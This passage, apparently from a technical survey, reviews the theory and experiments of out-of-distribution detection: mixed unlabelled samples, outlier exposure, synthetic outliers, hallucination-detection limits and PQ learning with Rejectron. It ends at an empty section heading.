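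In general, even unlimited data don't determine π. Suppose ID inputs are standard normal, outliers are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and π is 20%. The outlier density is at least half the ID density everywhere, so the outlier distribution is an equal mixture of the ID distribution and another distribution. The same unlabelled data are therefore consistent with π = 10% and outliers drawn only from that other distribution. Blanchard and colleagues call an outlier distribution proper if it has no such ID component. If it is proper, π is identifiable. Otherwise, the data determine only the smallest π consistent with them.

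A useful upper limit on π is harder to get. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no method can compute one that is valid for all distributions, even if the outliers are proper. The outliers may resemble ID inputs so closely that a sample of the given size doesn't reveal them. An estimate of π can converge to the truth as the data grow, but without further assumptions the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. The next guarantee requires an upper limit on π.

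### Guaranteeing that most outliers are caught

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) controls the miss rate instead of the false alarm rate. Its example is a classifier that counts insects in freshwater samples, where species missing from the training data could distort the scientific conclusions. The user wants to catch, say, 95% of the unfamiliar insects and will accept the false alarms this causes.

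The method starts with any anomaly score, higher for more suspicious inputs. Let $F_{\text{in}}(t)$, $F_{\text{out}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{mix}}(t)$ be the shares of ID inputs, outliers and unlabelled inputs that score at most t and therefore pass. Then

$$F_{\text{out}}(t)=\frac{F_{\text{mix}}(t)-(1-\pi)F_{\text{in}}(t)}{\pi}.$$

Everything on the right except π can be estimated from the two samples. The method picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most a target q. With n examples in each sample, the true miss rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the scores have continuous distributions and

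$$n>\frac12\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^2\Big(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\Big)^2.$$

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 7,900 examples of each kind at π = 0.5, 315,000 at π = 0.1 and 35 million at π = 0.01. In simulations with nine-dimensional Gaussian data, detection often missed the 95% target when the samples and π were small, as the theory predicts.

The guarantee holds for any score, but meeting it with a poor score means flagging many inliers. If the score is a random number, catching 95% of outliers means flagging 95% of inliers too.

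The user also has to supply π, and the result is sensitive to it. Suppose a threshold passes 90% of ID inputs and 83% of unlabelled ones. If π is 10%, the miss rate is (0.83 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 20%. A user who believes π is 8% would calculate a miss rate of 2.5% from the same data. Overestimating π is safer than underestimating it. A user who assumes 20% would calculate a miss rate of 55%, and so would choose a lower threshold, catch more outliers and raise more false alarms. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper bound on π is enough for the guarantee, as long as outliers tend to score at least as high as ID inputs.

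Blanchard and colleagues' theorem implies that this upper bound must come from outside the unlabelled data. Liu and colleagues suggest getting it from domain knowledge, earlier data or inspecting a sample of the inputs. For example, if people check 300 random inputs and find no outliers, they can be 95% confident that π is at most 1%. But with a bound of 1%, the formula requires the 35 million examples.

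### Training on the batch under test

The conformal p-values of the previous section limit false discoveries, but their scores come from ID data alone. *AdaDetect*, which Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, learns the score from the unlabelled batch as well:

1. Split the ID sample into a training part and a calibration part.
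2. Mix the calibration part with the test inputs.
3. Train a classifier to tell the training part from this mixture, and use the predicted probability of belonging to the mixture as the score.
4. Compute each test input's conformal p-value from the calibration part, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the chosen level q.

The p-values stay valid here, even though training on test inputs would ordinarily invalidate them. The training procedure treats all members of the mixture alike, so an ID test input is no more likely to get a high score than a calibration example is. If the ID inputs are exchangeable given the outliers, and no scores are tied, the expected share of false discoveries is at most q(1 − π), where π is the share of outliers in the batch. This bound holds for any classifier, even one that performs badly.

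Adding the calibration examples to the test inputs dilutes the outliers. If there are equal numbers of each, outliers make up only π/2 of the mixture. By the ratio argument above, this leaves the best ranking unchanged but makes it harder to learn. Marandon and colleagues prove that a classifier from a class with VC dimension V performs nearly as well as the best in its class if π is large compared with √(V/m), where m is the number of test inputs and the other samples are of similar size. For V = 10 and m = 1,000, this result requires π to be large compared with 10%.

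The experiments used 5,000 ID examples, 1,000 of them for calibration, and 1,000 test inputs, 100 of which were outliers. With q = 10%, the average share of false discoveries stayed at or below 10% on all six datasets. On four of them, AdaDetect with a random forest detected between 48% and 99% of the outliers, while an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, detected between 5% and 56% when trained on ID data alone. On the other two datasets, the random forest detected less than 5%. One of these contained handwritten digits, with fours as ID and nines as outliers. AdaDetect with a convolutional network detected 93% of the nines, while a network of the same type trained on fours alone detected 3%, so the gain came from training on the mixture and not just from a better model of images.

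The random split affects which inputs AdaDetect flags. Marandon and colleagues warn that a user could try several splits and report the most convenient result, and they point to later work by Bashari and co-authors that combines many splits.

### Filtering out candidate outliers

Instead of training on the whole mixture, a learner can first try to pick out the outliers. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, do this with a method called SAL (Separate And Learn). It uses the gradient of the classifier's loss, a vector that describes how the loss on one input would change with each of the network's weights. The gradient tends to be small for inputs that the network classifies confidently. The method has five steps:

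1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data, and compute the average gradient over those data.
2. Compute the gradient for each unlabelled input, with the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtract the average from step 1.
3. Find the direction v along which these differences are largest overall, measured by the sum of their squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of differences.
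4. Score each unlabelled input by its squared projection on v. Inputs that score above a threshold T, which about 95% of ID examples stay below, become candidate outliers.
5. Train a binary detector to separate the labelled ID data from the candidates, while continuing to train the network to classify ID inputs.

The first main theorem concerns the filter. Let R* be the lowest ID classification risk that the network can achieve, β a bound on how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and M the largest possible score. The theorem assumes that the weights and the loss are bounded. It also assumes that for every setting of the weights with low enough ID risk, the average gradients on ID and unlabelled inputs are more than ζ apart, and that (1 − η)ζ exceeds √(8βR*) for some η between 0 and 1. With enough data, with probability at least 0.9 and apart from terms that vanish as the samples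 grow,

$$\text{ID inputs selected}\le\frac{8\beta R^*}{T},\qquad \text{outliers overlooked}\le e=\frac{\max\{0,\,1-\Delta/\pi\}}{1-T/M},$$

where Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8βR* and both error rates are shares of their own group. According to a companion result, e is zero for a suitable η if

$$\zeta\ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta R^*}+1.011\sqrt{\pi}.$$

The second main theorem concerns the final detector. Under similar conditions, with probability at least 0.89, the sum of its ID and OOD risks exceeds the lowest achievable sum by at most

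$$\frac{3.5\,L\,e}{1-e}+\frac{9(1-\pi)L\beta R^*}{\pi(1-e)\,T}$$

plus vanishing terms, where L is the largest possible loss. If e and R* are both zero, the detector approaches the best one in its class.

However, the proof of the bound on overlooked outliers has a mistake. It shows that outliers have a high average score and then bounds the share with low scores, but it omits a division by M. A high average isn't enough, because if half the outliers score 0 and half score 10, the average is 5 but any positive threshold overlooks half of them. The condition on ζ can't be right either. When R* is zero, multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies ζ by 100, which can satisfy the condition without changing which inputs the filter selects. Correcting the proof replaces Δ/π with Δ/(πM), and e is then zero only if the outliers' average score reaches the maximum. The second theorem has the same problem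 because it uses e.

Even with the correction, the vanishing terms would be too large for the error bound to be informative in the experiments. They include √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of labelled examples. With about two million weights and 25,000 labelled images, this is about 9, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The case for SAL therefore depends on its experimental results.

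### How well filtering works

Du and colleagues used half of the CIFAR training images as labelled ID data and mixed the other half with outliers at π = 0.1. They trained a separate detector for each of five outlier datasets and tested it on other images from that dataset. The table shows the average miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
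| Best method trained on ID data only | 10.3% | 42.8% |
| WOODS, an earlier method using unlabelled data | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| SAL | 0.7% | 1.9% |

Near-OOD inputs were harder. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as the source of outliers, SAL missed 24.5% and WOODS 38.9%.

Most of the gain comes from training on the candidates. The gradient score missed 33.6% of outliers on CIFAR-100 when used directly as a detector. The filter also matters, since replacing it with the length of a different gradient raised SAL's miss rate from 1.9% to 23.8%.

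The filter makes many errors. With CIFAR-100 as ID and photographs of textures as outliers, it missed 30% of the outliers and selected 3.7% of the ID inputs. Out of 1,000 unlabelled inputs, 100 of them outliers, it would select about 70 outliers and 33 ID inputs, so about a third of the inputs used as outliers in training were ID. The final detector still missed only 5.7% of outliers. At π = 0.05, about half of the selected inputs were ID, and the detector missed 5.8% of outliers.

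Blanchard and colleagues' ratio argument may explain why this works. ID inputs among the candidates don't change the best ranking, as long as they are typical of ID data. The filter also raises the outlier share from 10% to about 68%, which makes the rarity of outliers less of a problem. But the ID inputs the filter selects are not typical, because they have unusual gradients, and the detector may learn to flag similar ID inputs. The filter also tends to leave out the outliers that most resemble ID data, so the detector gets fewer examples of the hardest cases.

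The filter is still a problem when outliers are rare. If its error rates stayed the same at π = 0.01, about 84% of the candidates would be ID. Du and colleagues tested values of π from 0.05 upwards.

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) extends the same approach to language models with HaloScope. HaloScope takes unlabelled text generated by a language model, uses the model's internal representations to estimate which passages are false, and trains a truthfulness classifier on those estimates.

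### Changes after the sample was collected

All these methods assume that the ID part of the unlabelled sample has the same distribution as the ID training data. If the ID data have drifted, a classifier trained to separate the two samples learns to recognise the drift. For example, if the spread of the ID data has increased, the classifier flags the tails even if the sample contains no outliers. The lower bound on π would also be positive, and AdaDetect's limit on false discoveries would no longer hold.

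The methods that train a detector for later use also assume that future outliers will resemble those in the sample, as Liu and colleagues state explicitly. Their guarantee still holds if π changes, but not if the outlier distribution does. The sample gives the learner no information about a new kind of outlier, and what it learned from the old kind may even make detection worse. For example, a detector that has learned to flag the narrow central band misses outliers in the tails, which a detector that flags low-density points would catch. This is less of a problem for AdaDetect because it trains on the batch it tests, but it has to be retrained for every new batch.

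Du and colleagues measured the effect for SAL. With CIFAR-10 as ID and a collection of random images as the outliers in the unlabelled sample, the average miss rate on the five usual outlier datasets was 7.5%, compared with 0.7% when the sample contained outliers from the test dataset. The best method trained on ID data alone missed more, at 10.3%. A seemingly small change can matter more. With CIFAR-100 as ID and cropped pictures from the Tiny ImageNet dataset in the unlabelled sample, SAL missed 43% of resized pictures from the same dataset.

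## Does training on some outliers help against others?

Developers who have no sample from deployment can still download images that are clearly not ID and train the network to recognise them. The outliers it meets later will come from other sources, so this helps only if the training carries over. The standard method is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For a classifier with K classes, it minimises

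$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x')\Big],$$

where x is an ID example with label y, and x′ is one of the collected (auxiliary) outliers. The left-hand term is the usual classification loss. The right-hand term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on x′. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. The detector then thresholds the maximum softmax probability, as without exposure.

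In the original experiments, the training outliers for CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and the test outliers came from other datasets. When set to catch 95% of the test outliers, the CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged 34.9% of ID inputs before exposure and 9.5% after it. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the false alarm rate fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. Surprisingly, a house-number classifier exposed only to natural photographs also became better at detecting emojis, with its false alarm rate falling from 11.4% to 0.3%.

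### What the detector estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out what such training would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. The simplest case is a network that only separates ID data from the training outliers. Let q(x) be its predicted probability that x is ID, f the ID density and g the density of the training outliers. The expected loss is

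$$-\int \big[f(x)\log q(x)+\lambda\,g(x)\log(1-q(x))\big]\,dx.$$

A flexible network can choose q(x) separately for each x. Setting the derivative to zero gives f/q = λg/(1 − q), so the best choice is

$$q(x)=\frac{f(x)}{f(x)+\lambda\,g(x)}.$$

This is the formula from Steinwart and colleagues' reduction, with collected outliers in place of artificial ones. It rises with the likelihood ratio f/g for any value of λ, so the network ranks inputs in the best possible order for detecting the training outliers.

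Outlier exposure adds the classifier's confidence to this ratio. At each x, the two loss terms pull the output towards the true class probabilities with weight f and towards equal probabilities with weight λg. The best output is the weighted average,

$$p^*(k\mid x)=q(x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{ID})+\frac{1-q(x)}{K},$$

so the maximum softmax probability becomes

$$\frac1K+q(x)\Big[\max_k p(k\mid x,\text{ID})-\frac1K\Big].$$

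An input scores high only if it looks more like ID data than like a training outlier and clearly belongs to one class. Some related methods estimate the ratio alone, as Bitterwolf and colleagues show for training that raises the energy score on ID data and lowers it on outliers. A classifier with an extra "background" class for outliers can provide either score, depending on which outputs the user reads.

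A detector whose score includes the classifier's confidence can fail even on the outliers it trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins. Half of its photographs show the side that is the same in every country, so the best prediction for them gives all K countries equal probability. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to predict equal probabilities for them too. The score is then 1/K for both, even though coins and poker chips are easy to tell apart and a background class would separate them.

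### When the new outliers are different

The ratio f/g can be a poor score for outliers that differ from those in training. Suppose ID inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the training outliers have mean 4 and the same standard deviation. Then g/f = exp(4x − 8), which rises with x. With a false alarm limit of 5%, the detector flags x > 1.645 and catches 99% of outliers like those in training. If the new outliers have mean −4, it catches about eight in a billion. With the same false alarm limit, a detector trained without outliers that flags inputs with low ID density, |x| > 1.96, catches 98% of either group.

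Real images show a milder version of this. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers. The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5%. The discriminator shares most of its network with a classifier, and the last column shows results when the discriminator's output is multiplied by the classifier's confidence.

| Test outliers | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Discriminator | Discriminator × confidence |
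|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, as in training | 63.7% | 3.5% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 77.5% | 58.8% |

The discriminator is almost perfect on the outliers it trained for, but it misses more CIFAR-100 images than a classifier that saw no outliers. Part of the reason may be that both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so they share traces of how they were collected and shrunk. A network can use such traces to separate OpenImages from CIFAR-10, but they don't help it detect CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that merely resizing the two training sources differently can produce perfect training accuracy and no transfer. In text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that exposure worked better after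 they processed the outliers to look more like the ID text.

With 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers, exposure missed only 26% of CIFAR-100 images. Researchers had removed the CIFAR images themselves from that collection, but not other pictures of the same kinds of object. The original results on CIFAR-100 are therefore weak evidence of transfer to truly unfamiliar outliers. (The creators of the collection have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.)

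A narrow outlier set can do more harm than good. When house numbers were the only training outliers, the discriminator missed none of them, but it missed all uniform noise and 96% of classroom photographs. An ordinary classifier missed 76% and 53%. Multiplying by the classifier's confidence reduced the misses to 0% and 55%, which is why Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product when the future outliers are unknown. (Their table for this experiment puts the ordinary classifier's results in the wrong columns. The figures here come from an earlier table with the same results.)

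### Why diversity can help

In the one-dimensional example, a more diverse training set solves the problem. If half of the training outliers have mean 4 and half have mean −4, the best detector flags |x| > 1.96 and catches 98% of each group. A detector trained only on the group with mean 4 catches one percentage point more of that group but almost none of the other. Even if only 1% of the training outliers have mean −4, the best detector still catches 88% of that group.

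A real network only estimates the ratio, but one guarantee still holds. If the type of outlier that later appears makes up a share c of the training outliers, its miss rate on them is at most the overall miss rate divided by c, because its misses are part of the total. If the detector misses 0.5% of the training outliers overall, it can miss at most 5% of a type that makes up 10% of them, and at most 50% of a type that makes up 1%. There is no guarantee for a type that is absent from the training outliers.

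Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, derive a more general bound. They assume that ID inputs and outliers occupy separate regions, that the training outliers cover part of the outlier region, and that the detector is a flexible neural network. Let H_aux be the set of detectors with the lowest possible error on the training distribution, and let h* be a detector with the lowest possible error on the test distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over M training examples, the risk of a detector h is at most

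$$\hat R_{\text{train}}(h)+E(h)+\sup_{h'\in H_{\text{aux}}}P\big(h'(x)\neq h^*(x)\big)+C+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}+\beta.$$

Here the first term is the error on the training sample, C measures the complexity of the network class, and β is four times the lowest achievable test error. E(h) compares h with a detector in H_aux, and Yao and colleagues assume that good training makes it small. The supremum accounts for new outliers. It is the worst a detector could do on test inputs even if it were perfect on the training distribution.

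By the theorem on diversity, adding new classes of training outlier can only lower the supremum or leave it unchanged, because detectors must meet more conditions and fewer remain in H_aux. A network that can represent any detector can represent one that passes everything outside the region of the training outliers. That detector is perfect in training but misses every test outlier outside the region, so if these make up a share u of test outliers, the supremum is πu. With π = 0.5 and half of the test outliers uncovered, it is 0.25. New classes reduce it only if they cover some of those uncovered outliers.

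The theorem compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the detector trained on more diverse outliers makes fewer errors. It also treats a region as covered no matter how few training examples fall there. Spreading a fixed number of examples over more classes leaves fewer for each, which can increase E(h).

In practice, the diversity of the training outliers seems to matter more than the number of images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more outliers with fewer false alarms. It was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and adding classes beyond fifty barely helped. Yao and colleagues started with ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes and found that removing images while keeping all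 the classes changed the results little. When they held the collection at 10% of its original size, removing classes made every method they tested clearly worse.

On a larger task, the gains depended on how similar the test images were to the training outliers. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID and the other 800 as training outliers, exposure reduced the miss rate on similar images from 70% to 59%. One of the two test sets of similar images came from a larger version of ImageNet. On less similar images, such as textures and photographs of species, the miss rate stayed at about 55%. Similarly, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest outliers but became slightly worse on noise.

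A detector that handles one type of outlier well can still miss some variations of it. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, trained an image generator on house numbers and searched its output for the pictures that each CIFAR-10 detector scored as most ID-like. The AUC of outlier exposure fell from 0.997 on ordinary house numbers to 0.620 on these pictures. Searching only over rotations, shifts and similar changes reduced it to 0.751. CSI, a detector that uses no training outliers, had an AUC of 0.893 on generated house numbers but only 0.484 on generated faces, where outlier exposure had 0.736. Because the search looked for worst cases, these results don't show how often such pictures would turn up in use.

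### Which region do synthetic outliers cover?

Collecting a diverse set of outliers is expensive, but new outliers can also be made from old ones. Yao and colleagues blend pairs of outlier images, giving more weight to the image that the current network scores as more ID-like. On CIFAR-100, the miss rate at 5% false alarms was 8.5% with this method, 12.6% with random weights, and 16.3% without blending.

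The proof that blending increases diversity assumes that a blend of two classes belongs to neither. It also requires the blend to be an outlier, which doesn't follow from that assumption. In the one-dimensional example, the midpoint between outliers at −4 and 4 is zero, the centre of the ID data. A blend of two photographs will rarely look like an ID image, so this gap in the proof probably matters less for images than for simpler data.

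Other methods create outliers from the ID data. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), one of the methods in Du's thesis, fits a Gaussian to the features of each ID class and draws artificial outliers from its low-density edge. In a simplified version, the outliers follow the ID density f, restricted to the lowest-density region that holds a share α of the ID data. Their density g is then f/α in that region and zero elsewhere, so the ratio g/f takes only two values. The best discriminator flags exactly that region, as a density threshold would.

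Training with such outliers can still improve the features, because the network learns to keep the region around each class free of ID data. But these outliers contain no information about where real outliers will fall. They do not cover real outliers whose features lie in the middle of a class, like the dogs that one network in the first section placed among its cats. The impossibility theorems also apply to a learner that generates outliers from ID data alone, because it still learns only from ID data.

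Generators can add information if they were trained on other data. Dream-OOD, another method in Du's thesis, produces outlier images with a text-conditioned diffusion model. Such a model can generate objects that the ID data don't contain, though the detector benefits only from those it generates for training.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared real outliers with simpler synthetic ones. Distorting images with noise didn't help, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern. They also tried a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained in competition with another network, here trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. With CIFAR-10 as ID, training on its images raised the AUC only from 0.88 to 0.90, while further training on real outliers raised it to 0.97.

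### Labelled errors and hallucinations

A similar contrast between normal examples and labelled errors appears in the theory of hallucinations, the false statements language models produce. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) treat the true statements as an unknown set K from a known list of possible sets, and the statements the language model can produce as another set, G. The detector sees the members of K one at a time and can check whether a given statement is in G. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether G contains anything outside K.

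Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify K from the same examples, which is impossible for most collections of sets. For example, let the statements be whole numbers, let K be either all of them or only those up to some unknown n, and let the model produce every number. Show the detector the number 1 repeatedly. It must eventually report a hallucination, since K may contain only 1. Then show it 2 until it reports one again, then 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every number is true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps reporting that it does. (The paper's own example, in which K contains all multiples of an unknown number, is in fact learnable, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually settles on that number.)

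Labelled false statements remove the difficulty, because the detector can report a hallucination as soon as it sees one that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable list of sets, provided that every possible statement eventually appears with its label. Their result does not limit how many labels the detector needs, and no outlier collection comes close to covering every possible statement. If the labels leave out one subject and all the model's errors are about that subject, the detector never reports them.

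## Can a model reject the right test points under any shift?

A user often needs to know only whether the model's prediction for an input is right, not where the input came from. Suppose the training inputs are spread over [0, 1], their labels switch from 0 to 1 at 0.6, and a test input arrives at 1.5. A detector based on density or distance would flag it. But if the labelling rule is known to be a threshold (0 below some point, 1 above it), the label at 1.5 must be 1, and the model can safely predict it. If the rule may instead be an interval, with label 1 inside and 0 outside, the interval could end at 1.2 or at 2. The training data fit both, so the model should abstain.

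The impossibility theorems don't apply to this goal. They count every accepted outlier as a mistake, but here accepting an outlier is a mistake only if the model predicts its label wrongly. For example, an outlier at 0.3 looks exactly like an ID input, but its label is 0 either way. The theorems also allow no connection between the training data and the outliers, while here the labelling rule connects them because it belongs to a known class and stays the same at test time. Finally, the learner receives the unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to reject.

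### Why the learner needs the test inputs

A model that rejects every input whose label the training data don't determine can end up rejecting nearly everything. Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it, and all 1,000 training inputs have label 0. A short enough interval could contain any unseen input without containing a training input, so the model would reject every unseen input, even if the test inputs came from the training distribution.

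*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) solves this by using the locations of the test inputs. Given 1,000 test inputs, the learner could reject any gap between neighbouring training inputs that contains more than 20 test inputs, and predict 0 elsewhere. The true interval contains no training inputs, so it fits inside one gap. Either the learner rejects that gap, or it makes at most 20 errors, which is 2% of the test set. If the test inputs come from the training distribution, the chance that any gap contains more than 20 of them is below 0.05%, so the learner almost never rejects anything. But if someone puts 500 test inputs into one gap, the learner rejects all 500. A detector that judges inputs one at a time can't do this, because each of the 500 looks ordinary on its own.

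### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this goal into a definition. Let C be a class of labelling rules with VC dimension d, and let f be the true rule, which belongs to C. The learner receives n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h makes predictions. It is a PQ learner if, for every P, Q and f, with probability at least 1 − δ,

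$$P_{x\sim Q}\big(h(x)\ne f(x)\text{ and }x\in S\big)+P_{x\sim P}\big(x\notin S\big)\le\varepsilon$$

once n is large enough. The second probability is the false alarm rate. The first takes the place of the miss rate, but it counts an accepted outlier only if the prediction is wrong.

The definition limits rejections on P and not on Q because no learner could promise few rejections on Q. If the rule may be an interval and every test input is at 1.5, the only way to guarantee few errors is to reject nearly all of them. A limit on P still implies one on Q when the two distributions are similar:

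$$P_{x\sim Q}(x\notin S)\le P_{x\sim P}(x\notin S)+\|P-Q\|_{\text{TV}}.$$

The last term is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with disjoint supports. If 90% of test inputs come from P and 10% come from outside the support of P, the learner rejects at most 10 percentage points more of Q than of P. The bound can be loose. In the threshold example, the distance is 1 when every test input is at 1.5, but the learner does not have to reject any of them.

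### How Rejectron works

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, looks for rules that fit the training data as well as h does but give different answers on the test inputs:

1. Train a classifier h from C that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among the rules in C that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
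3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the test set, reject every input, seen or unseen, on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the interval example, h might be the interval from 0.6 to 2. If a tenth of the test inputs are near 1.5, Rejectron can find the interval from 0.6 to 1.2 in step 2, which fits the training data equally well, and it then rejects every test input between 1.2 and 2 in step 3. If C contains only thresholds, every rule that fits the training data gives 1.5 the label 1, so Rejectron accepts it. Thresholds that fit the training data can disagree in the small gap between the training inputs on either side of 0.6, but Rejectron rejects inputs there only if the gap contains more than a fraction ε of the test set.

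The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule f agrees with h on all the training data, so it is always among the rules that step 2 considers. When Rejectron stops, each of these rules disagrees with h on accepted inputs that make up at most a share ε of the test set. This includes f, so the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the test set.

False alarms are rare because the rejected region contains no training inputs and has a simple shape. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and h and at most 1/ε other rules from C define the region. As in ordinary PAC learning, such a region is unlikely to hold much of P if n training inputs have all missed it. A smaller ε permits fewer errors but more rounds, and the bound on the false alarm rate grows like d ln n/(nε). To balance the two, Goldwasser and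 colleagues set

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is then at most 2ε* and the false alarm rate at most ε*. For intervals (d = 2) and δ = 0.05, reducing ε* to 5% takes about 79,000 inputs of each kind. If errors are measured on the given test set rather than on future inputs from Q, a tighter bound keeps both rates below 5% with about 25,000. This bound holds even if an adversary who knows the training data, f and h replaces any of the test inputs.

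### The price of not knowing the shift

In ordinary learning the error shrinks like d/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Here the bound shrinks only like √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can do better in general.

For example, suppose 99% of the ID data is at a single point and the other 1% is spread evenly over 100 cells, while the test inputs are spread evenly over the cells alone. At most one cell has label 1. Suppose the learner has seen only 0 labels after 10,000 training examples, with no examples from about 37 of the cells. It can reject inputs from those 37 cells, which means rejecting 0.37% of ID inputs, or accept them and risk being wrong on 1% of test inputs. More unlabelled inputs don't help, because the learner still can't tell which cell, if any, has label 1. With 100 times as many training examples, both percentages are only ten times smaller if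 there are 1,000 cells that together hold 0.1% of the ID data.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, recover the faster rate by charging a fixed cost c for each abstention on the test set, where an error costs 1, and setting no separate limit on rejections on P. Their learner considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses how often to abstain on each test input so that the cost under the worst of these rules is as low as possible. The expected cost per test input is at most

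$$c\,\|P-Q\|_{\text{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

If a tenth of the test inputs come from outside the training distribution and c = 0.1, the bound is 1.6% for intervals with 10,000 examples. Abstaining on exactly that tenth would already give a loss of 1%, so not knowing which inputs they are adds little.

### The cost of computation

These bounds concern the amount of data, but step 2 can also take a very long time to compute. For this step, Rejectron labels each remaining test input with the opposite of h's prediction, adds n + 1 copies of each training example, and finds the rule in C with the fewest errors on the combined data. Usually no rule in C fits all of the data, so this is agnostic learning, which means finding the best rule when some labels may be arbitrarily wrong. Agnostic learning is computationally hard even for some very simple classes.

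*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proves that PQ learning requires only reliable learning, in which one kind of error matters far more than the other. A positive reliable learner returns a classifier that almost never labels a 0 as 1. The classifier misses only slightly more of the true 1s than the best rule in C that never labels a 0 as 1. A fully reliable learner can also do this with the labels swapped.

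Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first splits the inputs by h's prediction. Where h predicts 0, it combines the training inputs, which keep their true labels, with the test inputs, which are all labelled 1. The reliable learner then finds a region that contains many test inputs but almost no training inputs labelled 0, and the algorithm rejects that region. It repeats this until the learner finds little more to reject. The true rule f never labels a 0 as 1 on these data. If h is wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, f labels those inputs 1, so the reliable learner has to find a region about as large. The algorithm treats the inputs where h predicts 1 the same way, with the labels reversed.

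Conversely, a PQ learner can be used to learn reliably from noisy data. Its training set is the inputs labelled 0, and its unlabelled test set is the inputs labelled 1. The resulting classifier outputs 1 on any input that the PQ learner rejects or classifies as 1. The PQ learner rejects few training inputs and can also keep its errors on them low, so the classifier outputs 1 on few inputs labelled 0. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors in running time.

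Kalai and Kanade give evidence that PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning but easier than agnostic learning. A parity rule outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in some unknown subset are 1. If the training data contain 110 with label 1 and 011 with label 0, their bitwise sum modulo 2, 101, must have label 1. A PQ learner can therefore accept every input that is a sum of training inputs and reject the rest. This method fails when the labels are noisy, and *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still lists efficient learning of noisy parities as an open question.

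Conjunctions, which output 1 if every bit in some unknown subset is 1, are easy to learn in the ordinary sense. But an efficient PQ learner for them would give an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions. No such DNF learner was known when *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) appeared, and the best algorithm it reports, which is more than twenty years old, takes time $2^{O(m^{1/3})}$ on m bits. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) show that efficient PQ learners exist for some classes when the training distribution is known, such as a Gaussian.

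### When the class is wrong or too large

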